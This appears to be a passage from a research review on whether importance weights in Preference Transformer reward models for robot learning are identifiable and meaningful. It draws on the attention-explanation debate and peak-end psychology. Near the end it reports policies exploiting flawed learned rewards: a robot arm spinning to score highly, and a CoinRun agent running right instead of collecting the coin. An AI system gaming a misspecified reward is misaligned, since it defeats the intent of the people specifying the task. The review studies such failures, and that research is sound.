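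$$\tilde r_t=H\,(F_t-F_{t-1}),\qquad \tilde w_t=\frac1H.$$

In the new segment score, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\tilde w_t\,\tilde r_t=(F_1-F_0)+(F_2-F_1)+\dots+(F_H-F_{H-1})=F_H-F_0=F_H.$$

This is the original score of the whole segment. Each new reward depends only on the steps up to $t$, so it is the kind of non-Markovian reward that Kim and colleagues allow.

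For segment A, suppose the original model scores the first step alone at 0.30, the first two steps at 0.25, the first three at 0.40, the first four at 0.55 and all five at 0.50. The model recomputes its attention each time, so rescaling the weights in the first table would not give these scores. Starting from zero, the score changes by 0.30, −0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and −0.05. Multiplying these changes by five gives rewards of 1.5, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and −0.25, and their average is 0.50, as before.

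The two models agree on every pair of segments of length $H$, including unlabelled pairs, even though one has a spike at step 3 and the other has no spikes. Collecting more labels of this kind could therefore never show which model is right.

Equal weights are only one possibility. For any positive weights $u_t$ that add up to one, the rewards $(F_t-F_{t-1})/u_t$ also reproduce the score, so one could put 60% of the weight on the first step of every segment. The intermediate scores don't have to come from the original model either. One can replace $F_1$ to $F_{H-1}$ with any numbers computed from the steps so far, because they all cancel. Setting them to zero puts the whole verdict into the last reward. These four versions give segment A the same score:

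| Version | Weights | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 |
| Equal weights | 0.20 at every step | 1.5, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 |
| Most weight on step 1 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 |
| Equal weights, all reward at the end | 0.20 at every step | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2.5 |

The products of weight and reward also differ between versions, so using a baseline would not solve the problem. The labels constrain only the segment scores, and only up to a constant.

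The construction also means that, once rewards can depend on the past, adding importance weights doesn't let a model express any preferences about fixed-length segments that a plain sum of rewards can't. This fits the good results of PrefMMT, which has history-dependent rewards and no explicit weights. Weights might still make some patterns easier to learn from a few hundred labels.

Language model researchers use nearly the same formula in practice. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) take an existing reward model and give each token a reward equal to the score of the text up to and including that token minus the score of the text before it. These rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best. Li and colleagues conclude that the best policy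 under the original reward is still best under the new ones, although the new rewards may help a policy learn faster.

This reassurance doesn't fully apply to robots. A language model's episode is one complete response, but a robot's episode can be much longer than the 100 steps that a Preference Transformer takes in. The Preference Transformer scores each step using a window that moves forward with it, so successive windows start at different steps and the intermediate scores no longer cancel over the episode. Two versions of the reward model that agree on every labelled segment can then train different policies.

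### Step values that the labels leave free

Nikulkov trained reward models of seven sizes and types on pairs of responses, then tested both their final outputs and their free intermediate values. At the end of the responses, the models scored the preferred response higher in 84% to 94% of test pairs. Halfway through, they did so in 48% to 60%, not much better than guessing. The differences between successive outputs would still add up to the correct final score, but most of them would be noise.

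He then added two penalties to the preference loss. One pulls the output at each token towards the output at the end, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. Each penalty is smallest when every output equals the expected final score given the text so far. With both penalties, the largest model's accuracy halfway through rose from 60% to 89%, while its accuracy at the end hardly changed (93.5% and 93.6%). The second-smallest model's halfway accuracy rose only from 52% to 58%.

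In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's outputs fluctuate throughout the list. With the penalties, the output drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the later, correct numbers. You could not tell from the final accuracies alone which model would locate the mistake.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a different type of reward model, which scores mathematical reasoning by comparing the probabilities that two language models give to each token. Training normally constrains only the total for a whole solution, which leaves the credit for individual tokens "weakly identified". Gao, Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to predict from every partial solution whether the final answer would be correct, and used the change in the predicted value from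 one step to the next as the step reward. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a small model's average score rose from between 25 and 28 to 39 out of 100. Its ability to pick the best of several complete solutions improved much less, from about 26% to 28%.

Both methods use ordinary labels on whole responses and add an assumption about what the intermediate values should mean, which lets the labels determine those values. If the scores 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50 in the example predicted the final score well, one could say that steps 3 and 4 each raised segment A's expected final score by 0.15.

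Such predictions depend on how similar segments usually continue. If robots that plant a leg badly nearly always flip over, most of the drop will come at the foothold, even if the judge cares only about the flip. The location of the drop may help find the cause of a failure, but it is not necessarily the moment the judge responded to.

### What selects the weights that training finds

If the labels don't determine a trained Preference Transformer's weights, something else must have helped to, and one influence is the architecture. The preference attention layer can easily produce equal weights by making all the queries zero. The rewards that go with them are harder to produce, because the causal transformer would have to compute the score of every partial segment. The small network in most of Kim and colleagues' experiments, with one causal layer, can probably do this only roughly, so some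 divisions between weights and rewards may be much easier for it to produce than others. Larger networks have more freedom, and Kim and colleagues used one for the double backflip, with three layers and eight attention operations per layer.

The architecture may also make spikes more likely. To separate a winning segment from a losing one, the network can spread its rewards further apart or shift weight towards the extreme ones. In segment A, putting all the weight on step 4 would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.90 without changing any rewards. So spikes could appear even when the judge gave every moment equal emphasis. The models that Kim and colleagues trained with a scripted teacher would be good for checking this, but the paper reports only policy scores for them.

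The weights also depend on where training starts. If the queries and keys are small at first, their matches are close to zero and the weights are close to equal. Training then moves the weights away from equality as long as this helps to fit the labels, but the changes shrink as the model becomes confident about each pair. Two runs that start from different random numbers can therefore end with different weights.

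Kim and colleagues also use two common methods to prevent overfitting. Weight decay shrinks all the network's parameters slightly at each update, which works against sharp attention peaks because they need a high match score between query and key. Dropout sets a random tenth of the attention values to zero during training, so a model that relies on a single step does badly whenever that step is dropped. Both settings are unrelated to the judge but can affect how tall and narrow a spike becomes.

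Finally, the network is trained on only 1,000 labelled pairs. With 10,000 updates of 256 pairs each, it is trained on each pair about 2,560 times. Many settings of its parameters would fit so few labels, including some that fit chance patterns in these particular clips. More data would remove these chance patterns, but not the freedom shown by the equal-weight construction.

### What would give the weights more meaning

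One remedy is to require Markovian rewards. The equal-weight construction then fails in general, because the change in a score when a step is added usually depends on the steps before it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in the standard model without importance weights, comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, of any length, fully determine a Markovian reward at every possible step. This result assumes unlimited data and a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

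That result relies on very flexible comparisons, such as one between a single step and an empty segment. If the judge compares only complete trajectories from the start, the reward is again ambiguous. We can add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that has the same value at all starting states and is zero at any final state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving the same constant for every trajectory, so the comparisons don't change. This is potential shaping. The equal-weight construction relies on the same cancellation, but with a function of the whole history instead of the current state. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length and finite datasets to future work, and preference learning for robots usually has both.

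However, requiring the rewards to be Markovian isn't enough to determine the importance weights. If each weight can depend on the whole segment, many sets of weights give the same weighted average of the same rewards. For example, with the same rewards for segment A, weights of 0.23, 0.12, 0.10, 0.32 and 0.23 also give a score of 0.50, but the spike moves from step 3 to step 4. If each weight can depend only on the current state, the labels can at best determine the product of weight and reward, as in Zhang and Kashima's model.

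Another remedy is sparsity, a preference for models that give large weights to only a few steps. Zhang and Kashima's first penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, would have no effect in a Preference Transformer, whose weights are positive and always add up to one. A penalty on evenly spread weights would work, but it would be risky if rewards can depend on earlier steps. The sparsest solution puts all the weight on one step, and the last step can always be that step, because its reward can summarize the whole segment. Sparsity therefore needs to be combined with a limit on how much history each reward can use. Even then, sparsity selects a simple explanation among those that fit, and the judge may have responded to many moments.

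The weights can also come from outside the preference labels. Gao and colleagues argue in their SPW paper that the Preference Transformer's attention weights are "difficult to interpret" because the model relies only on labels for whole trajectories. If the weights are fixed in advance, the model only has to learn the rewards, but the weights can't show which steps mattered to the judge.

Labels for individual steps would address the ambiguity most directly. Nikulkov reports an average ProcessBench score of 44.9 for an eight-billion-parameter model trained only on whether final answers were correct, and 78.3 for a model trained on step labels. The second model is nine times as large, so the labels don't account for the whole difference. Step labels are also expensive, which is one of the main reasons for learning from comparisons of whole segments instead.

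## How can the weights be tested against the reward model?

Many sets of weights can fit the same preference labels, but a trained reward model contains only one set, and experiments can show how its scores depend on those weights. Most of the useful experiments come from a dispute that began in 2019 among language researchers over whether attention weights explain what a text classifier does.

### The dispute over attention in text classifiers

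Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In a typical one, a bidirectional LSTM processes a film review in both directions and produces one vector per word. The network then takes an average of these vectors, weighted by attention, and uses it to classify the review as positive or negative. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the classification. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights did explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs.

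Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the input for one word changes slightly. Leave-one-out is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, $\tau$ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

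Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights within a text often made little difference to the output, even when one word had a large weight. They also searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 with both. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the weights did alter the output for patients with the disease, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

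Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas no network had produced the alternative weights. Searching for weights separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom, because the weights of the 179 words in an average film review only have to produce one given number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

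In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that take training into account. They first retrained the classifiers with equal attention weights. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, but by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. They dropped the news datasets from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. The weights were stable for short review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it isn't surprising that very different weights could be found for those patients.

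Another test trained an adversary, a second network that had to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, an adversary reached an F1 of 0.906 with weights at an average distance of 0.41 from the originals, out of a maximum of 0.69. On diabetes data, an adversary could also reach a distance of 0.41 without lowering the F1, but at 0.65 the F1 fell to 0.690.

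Finally, they fixed the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately and trained the rest of that network. The table gives its F1 scores with weights from different sources. The adversaries' weights here were at a distance of roughly 0.6.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
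| The simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights were more useful than equal weights on all four datasets, while the adversary's were worse than equal weights on two. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words, but that the adversaries are a reason not to look for "one true, faithful interpretation" in those weights. The last test shows that the heavily weighted words help to predict the label, which could be true even if the original network relied on other words, so it is weaker evidence about the network than about the texts.

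Later work didn't settle the matter. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts that Serrano and Smith could reverse a classifier's decision more easily by removing words with large gradients than words with large attention weights, while Vashishth and colleagues found attention more informative in other kinds of language task. Neely and colleagues found little agreement among a range of importance measures, which undermines using any one of them as a standard. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much the vector at each position reveals about the output. Weights from additive attention, which computes each one with a small network, tracked this information better than weights from dot-product attention. When weights were nearly equal, their order meant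 little. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, still described the question as debated and chose to avoid it.

### What carries over to reward models

It is tempting to think that the Preference Transformer escapes these problems because its segment score is an exact weighted average of single numbers, the step rewards. But the yes-or-no classifiers had this property too. If $h_t$ is the vector for word $t$ and $\theta$ is the learned vector in the output layer, the number that determines the classifier's output is

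$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t),$$

which has the same form as $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$. The classifiers' weights nevertheless disagreed with gradients and deletions.

Jain and Wallace suspect that the layers before the average cause the problem. An LSTM vector can contain information from the entire text, so a large weight at position 40 isn't necessarily a large weight on word 40. The Preference Transformer's causal layer also mixes time steps, although each step can only receive information from earlier ones. The higher correlations in networks that process each word separately suggest that the weights would be easier to trust in a model with Markovian rewards, such as Zhang and Kashima's.

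Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights is not worth repeating on reward models, because simple arithmetic yields other weights with the same average whenever the step rewards vary. An adversary is a more demanding test, because one network has to produce the alternative weights for every segment. But the equal-weight construction shows that a large enough network could always pass when rewards can depend on the past, so a successful adversary would mainly show how much freedom a network of a given size has.

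The tests should also measure changes in the segment score instead of the probability. When one segment's score is already 4 higher than the other's, the model gives it a 98.2% chance of being preferred, and raising the difference to 6 increases this only to 99.8%. Some changes that looked negligible in the text classifiers may have been large changes that the final conversion to a probability made look small.

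### Tests on a trained model

The most direct test is to replace the states and actions in a short window of a segment, run the whole network again, record how much the score changes, and repeat this along the segment. If replacing windows with large weights changes the score no more than replacing windows with small weights, the weights are a poor guide to what affects the score. A variant based on Serrano and Smith's test would replace windows in order of weight until the predicted preference reverses, then check whether another order, such as gradient size, reverses it with fewer replacements.

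Choosing the replacement is difficult. Copying the neighbouring step changes almost nothing, because 100 steps cover only about three seconds. Averaging many states can produce a pose that no robot could take, and the model's response to it may be arbitrary. Even a realistic replacement can clash with what follows. If the robot in the maze is given a good foothold at step 55 but still flips at step 70, the network receives a sequence that could never happen. Running the simulator again from step 55 would avoid the clash, but the change in score would then reflect both how the model uses step 55 and what the better foothold caused afterwards, such as the robot staying on its feet. It would help to try several kinds of replacement and trust only the differences that appear with all of them.

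Shuffling the weights takes less computation. This test keeps the step rewards fixed, assigns the weights to random steps and counts how many of the model's preferences change. If few change, the position of a spike in the weights hardly affects the model's preferences. This could happen because the rewards are nearly constant along the segment, so any set of weights gives nearly the same average.

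A change in the score after shuffling the weights doesn't show that the step with the largest weight was decisive. In segment A from the earlier example, shuffling can lower the score from 0.50 to 0.29 or raise it to 0.685, even though removing the step with the largest weight doesn't change the score.

Another test is to rank the steps by gradient, meaning how fast the segment score changes with each step's state and action, and compare this with their ranking by weight. Jain and Wallace computed gradients with the attention held fixed. In the Preference Transformer, changing one step alters the weights of all the others, so it would be better to compute gradients both with the attention fixed and with it free to change. A low correlation between the rankings would count against the weights, though not decisively. Gradients describe only very small changes, and their size depends on the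 units of the input, so a joint's speed can look more important than its angle because of how the designers scaled it. The order of the many weights close to 0.01 may also be mostly noise, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest, so the comparison should concentrate on the clear peaks.

### Tests that need new training runs

Learned weights can be tested by retraining the same causal transformer on the same labels with every weight fixed at $1/H$, then comparing the two models' predictions on new pairs. If the model with equal weights predicts just as well, learned weights aren't needed to fit the preferences, though they could still affect the predictions of the model that has them. Even if learned weights improve the predictions, this doesn't show that the spikes are on the right steps.

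To compare training runs, researchers can train several models that differ only in their random starting points, find segments that the models score similarly, and check whether the weights peak at the same steps. If they don't, a spike reflects one training run and can't be a reliable sign of what the judge cared about, though each model's weights could still describe that model correctly. Matching peaks are also ambiguous, because the architecture could push every run towards the same pattern, such as a spike on the last step.

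One can check that possibility by training on random labels. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 study of saliency maps that trained an image classifier on randomly assigned labels. Many of the methods still produced sensible-looking maps, although the network had learned nothing useful about the images. One could similarly shuffle the judge's choices among the pairs and train a Preference Transformer on them. If its weights still spiked at turns and flips, the original spikes would be poor evidence about preferences. With only 1,000 pairs, the network might memorise the random labels and use unusual movements to tell the clips apart. Spikes at those movements would then be faithful to the model but unrelated to anyone's preferences.

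A more informative test changes what the labels reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues did something similar with driving agents, although they examined attention in the agent's policy rather than in a reward model. They compared three agents that had the same architecture, training data and random seed but different hand-written rewards. The basic reward penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal reward added an incentive to follow the route, and the complete reward also covered comfort, speed and the time left before a possible collision. At each moment the network received 280 items of information, ten of which were points along the planned route. Those ten received 7.1% of the attention under the basic reward, 33.5% under the minimal reward and 16.4% under the complete reward.

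The jump from 7.1% to 33.5% would be expected if attention follows the reward, but the first figure comes from only three driving scenarios, compared with 50 for each of the others. The fall to 16.4% is harder to interpret because the complete reward contains exactly the same incentive to follow the route as the minimal one. Attention adds up to one, so the route's share can fall just because something else has become important. Importance weights also add up to one, so a lower weight on a turn doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reward depends less on turning.

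A study of importance weights should compare steps within a segment before averaging over segments, because pooling all the steps mixes changes within a segment with differences between segments. In a study of driving agents, the correlation between collision risk and attention to other road users was 0.09 for the agent with the complete reward when all time steps were pooled. It averaged 0.29 when calculated separately within each drive where the risk varied enough.

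Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used saliency maps instead of attention weights. They added up the saliency of each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or a paddle in Pong, and tracked each object's share during training. They used the same set of screens throughout, so any change in the shares had to come from the network. They compared agents trained with different rewards, then tested how the agents behaved, and found unintended strategies that the rewards had encouraged.

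To apply this idea to a preference model, one could have two scripted teachers label the same segments, one that penalises falls heavily and one that ignores them, and then train a model on each teacher's labels. The weights should differ at the falls. If they look the same in both models, they probably reflect how the robot moves rather than what the labels reward. A difference would show that the weights respond to the labels, but not that they explain a particular score.

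### Planting a deciding event

With a scripted teacher, one can also know in advance which event decided each choice. In the robot maze, for example, the teacher could reject any clip in which the robot flips over and otherwise choose at random. The flip then decides every pair in which only one clip contains a flip. One would train the model, check that it predicts these choices, and count how often the largest weight falls near the flip. If "near" means within a window of ten steps out of 100, a weight placed at random would fall there about 10% of the time. If the model predicts the choices well but its rate is close to 10%, that would be evidence against reading the spikes as critical events.

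Early and colleagues built several tasks with a hidden rule of this kind, including the key task described earlier. In most of them, an agent moves around a flat area for 100 steps, and the recorded state contains only its position. In the charger task, the reward in the treasure zone grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone. In the timer task, the agent loses 1 point for each step in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains 1 point for each step there after that. Because a program defines the true reward at each step, researchers can measure how well a model recovers it.

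Their models learned only from the total reward of each trajectory. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of them on the key task, averaged over ten runs. The second model predicts only the total, from the LSTM's final state. Its step rewards are the changes in the predicted total as the trajectory gets longer, the same differences that the equal-weight construction uses. The third and fourth models predict a reward for each step and add these rewards up. The fourth model's output layer also receives the current state and action directly.

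| Model | Error in the total | Error in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM predicting the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM predicting step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that predicted the totals best was, on average, nearly as wrong about step rewards as the model without memory, although its results varied greatly between runs. A model can therefore fit labels for whole trajectories well and still make large errors on individual steps. The size of these errors depends partly on the architecture.

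Early and colleagues also restricted the LSTM's hidden state to two numbers so that they could plot it. In the best model for the key task, the states before and after the agent picks up the key formed separate groups. For the charger task, they wrote short test trajectories by hand, such as one where the agent stays in the charging zone after it is fully charged, and tracked the hidden state along them. The best model was also fairly robust to bad labels. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it performed as badly as the model without memory with correct labels.

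The design of these experiments can also be used to test importance weights, but the error figures don't apply to them. The experiments use total rewards as labels, which measure how good a trajectory was, whereas a choice between two clips shows only which was better. Total rewards also determine the level of the rewards, which preferences don't. None of the models has importance weights, so a Preference Transformer could recover the step rewards in the key task and still have uninformative weights.

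The key task also shows why an experimenter has to define the deciding event before looking at the weights. Suppose the agent picks up the key at step 20 and enters the treasure zone at step 60. The agent earns all its reward from step 60 onwards, but would have earned none without the key. Weight on the later steps correctly shows where the reward arises, but replacing step 20 would probably change the score most. Accepting a spike at either step makes the test easier to pass.

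A clear failure could mean either that the weights don't describe the model, or that they correctly describe a model that computes the right preferences in another way, for instance by giving a low reward to every step after the flip. Replacing the flip in the input and checking whether the score changes would help to distinguish these two cases.

### Which tests researchers have run

Kim and colleagues, Zhang and Kashima, and Verma and Metcalf describe few of these tests in their papers on importance weights.

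| Test | What these papers report |
|---|---|
| Replacing steps in a segment | No results; Zhang and Kashima removed states from an imitation agent's training data, which does not test the reward model |
| Shuffling the weights | No results |
| Comparing weights with gradients | No results |
| Retraining with equal weights | Verma and Metcalf did this for weights from a world model; Kim and colleagues report no such control |
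| Comparing training runs | No results for the weights, although Kim and colleagues trained eight reward models per dataset |
| Training on random labels | No results |
| Planting a deciding event | No results |

Other groups may have run some of the missing tests, and Zhao and colleagues' version of PrefMMT without cross-attention comes close to the equal-weight control. Two of the tests, shuffling the weights and computing gradients, need no new labels or training. For another, Kim and colleagues could have compared the weights of models they had already trained.

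### Checks that do not use the weights

Other methods examine a learned reward directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) combined saliency maps with handmade inputs. They trained their reward models on known rewards rather than preferences, which should make the task easier.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 when it moves onto a goal block and covers it. The true reward function locates the goal in the image before the move and checks whether the agent covers it afterwards. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. They tested this guess with images that never occur in the game. With no goal on the grid, the model gave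 a reward close to 1. When the agent had reached one of two goals, the model gave a reward close to 0, because the other goal was still visible. With many goals, the reward was negative.

In this game, an importance weight would have peaked at the right moment whichever of the two rules the model had learned, because both give a reward when the agent covers the goal. Saliency over the parts of an image can suggest what the model responds to at that moment. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the most salient region was the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. Zhang and Kashima were therefore sensible to hide the score in BeamRider.

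Michaud and colleagues used their saliency map to form a guess and their artificial images to check it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 paper on game-playing agents, recommends the same approach. It uses saliency maps to form hypotheses and tests those hypotheses by changing the state of the game. According to Beylier and colleagues, it found that researchers had verified only 7% of claims based on saliency maps by experiment. Kim and colleagues' statement about critical events is a similar claim, based on importance weights instead of a saliency map.

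*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward by comparing two short pieces of behaviour that start from the same state. For example, if a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight but 2 for swerving, the reader can infer that the reward penalises swerving. The alternative behaviour comes from running the simulator with different actions, so it is always physically possible. A search program chooses pairs that differ clearly in reward but are otherwise similar, and it also applies four other criteria.

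One test used a reward function learned from demonstrations in a grid world, where the player rescues people from a burning building. A neural network, standing in for a human reader, was trained on 800 explanations and then predicted the rewards of new pieces of behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so it learned a good deal about the reward function but also missed a lot. Explanations from the search program were more useful than randomly generated ones. No people took part, and the network received 46 hand-made features that a person would have had to notice unaided.

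For a preference model, this method could supply realistic replacements to use in the test that changes part of a segment. It can also show the effect of a whole manoeuvre, which no single step's weight captures. But it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and many datasets of recorded behaviour don't come with one.

Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to find out why their reward model for reaching a target led a robot arm to fold up and spin. The training data contained a slight correlation between high reward and fast joints, so the model had learned to reward speed a little. Spinning made the joints move far faster than in any training clip, and this small error dominated the learned reward. Under that reward, the spinning policy scored a total of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on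 something that is only correlated with what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known case from the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting it.

Removing joint angles and speeds from the input greatly improved the reaching policy, but this fix doesn't work for every task. In the feeding task, the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the model needed. Hiding relevant information also caused failures. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model could observe everything relevant. Errors in the preferences made the policies much worse, even though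 accuracy on new pairs stayed high.

These failures appeared in states that the training clips didn't cover, so tests of importance weights on recorded segments could all succeed and still miss them. One should therefore repeat the tests on segments produced by a policy trained on the learned reward, where a spinning arm would show up.

### Why a good policy is weak evidence

Papers on importance weights mostly report how well a policy does after training on the learned reward, but a policy can do well even when that reward is wrong. In Michaud and colleagues' grid world, the model with the wrong rule trained a policy almost as good as one trained on the true reward, even after they added a second goal. In Early and colleagues' timer and lunar lander tasks, agents trained with the best learned model outperformed agents given the true reward and hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest that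 some of the model's errors may have made the tasks easier to learn.

Another problem is that a policy trained on a fixed dataset can score well even when the reward carries no information. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero or another constant. On many of these datasets, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on the true rewards. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a learned reward, and even weaker evidence about the importance weights that helped to train it.

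*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect with zero rewards, random rewards and even the true rewards with their signs reversed. It appeared on dozens of datasets and with several algorithms, including IQL, which Kim and colleagues used. The paper's explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions whose consequences the dataset doesn't show, and that longer recordings tend to show good behaviour because recordings often stop early when something goes wrong. An agent that tries to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible will then behave well whatever the rewards are. In one small example, recordings ended when the agent touched lava but continued if it reached a key, and the agent went to the key under all three wrong rewards.

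This might explain how the Preference Transformer produced a good policy on the Hopper dataset where its step rewards didn't track the benchmark's. It can't explain every result, because scores in Kim and colleagues' maze tasks depended heavily on the reward. Shin and colleagues recommend using datasets with varied behaviour or recordings of several tasks, where a trivial reward does noticeably worse than the true one.

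Li, Misra and colleagues suggest also training policies on wrong rewards, to measure how much of a score comes from the data. If a policy trained with zero rewards scores 80 and two reward models lead to scores of 83 and 85, we learn very little about either model from the comparison. If zero rewards lead to a score of 10, both models have learned something useful. Even then, Kim and colleagues train their policies without the importance weights. Accuracy on new preference pairs is a better measure of what the weights contribute, because the weights are part of the score used to predict each preference.

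## Do the weights match what the human judges responded to?

Importance weights could describe a reward model perfectly without reflecting the judge's reasons. In the maze clip, for example, the model could rely on the bad foothold while the judge reacted only to the flip. Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that their weights capture "the events critical to the human decision". Their evidence is the pair of weight curves from the maze, and they cite psychological research to argue that unequal weights are plausible.

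### Judging an experience by its peak and its end

The cited research is Daniel Kahneman's work on how people evaluate experiences that last for some time. In one experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Each student then chose which trial to repeat.

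The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose it. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly dropped during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people seem to average their discomfort at the worst moment and the last one rather than add it all up.

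*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) used film clips of 21 to 125 seconds, which is closer to preference learning. It proposes that people form a weighted average of their momentary feelings, with weights that add up to one and are zero for most moments. This has the same form as the Preference Transformer's segment score, with feelings in place of step rewards. The study's 32 viewers moved a slider to report their feelings second by second and rated each clip when it ended. The sum of the peak and final feelings correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 on average for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones.

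This doesn't show that unequal weights predict ratings better than equal ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the mean feeling over each clip, but dropped it because it "offered no new information". They had chosen clips without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier, so that the content stayed much the same throughout. In the unpleasant clips, peak and final feelings had a correlation of 0.91. When most moments feel alike, almost any set of weights gives a similar average.

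They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged someone else's experience from a series of discomfort ratings, a task more like judging a robot. The peak and final ratings together explained 94% of the variance in the judgements. People thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds a further period of discomfort. Summing the ratings gives the wrong order (19 against 15). Averaging the peak and final ratings gives the right order (6 against 8), but so does averaging all the ratings (4.75 against 5). The example is therefore evidence against summing, but not against equal weights. For two clips of the same length, summing and averaging all the ratings always give the same ranking.

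Later research supports the general pattern but also shows its limits. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large effect of peaks and ends, stronger than the effects of duration or of how an experience began. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, average discomfort explained a separate part of people's later ratings, as did peak and final discomfort. The classic experiments involved strong feelings, but *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research on ordinary days, where an average weighted by duration predicted people's evaluations best and endings hardly mattered.

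A three-second clip of a walking robot probably arouses little feeling. The tasks also differ, since Kahneman's participants reported how good or bad an experience was, while Kim and colleagues judged which clip did more to achieve a stated goal. The wording of the question can matter too, as Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects in judgements of well-being depended on whether the question was general or specific.

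The peak-end rule predicts that the weights will usually be high in the last few steps of a segment. Kim and colleagues could have checked this by averaging their weight curves over all the segments, but they don't report such an average. Even a clear rise at the end would be ambiguous, because the network can also use the last step's reward to summarise the whole segment.

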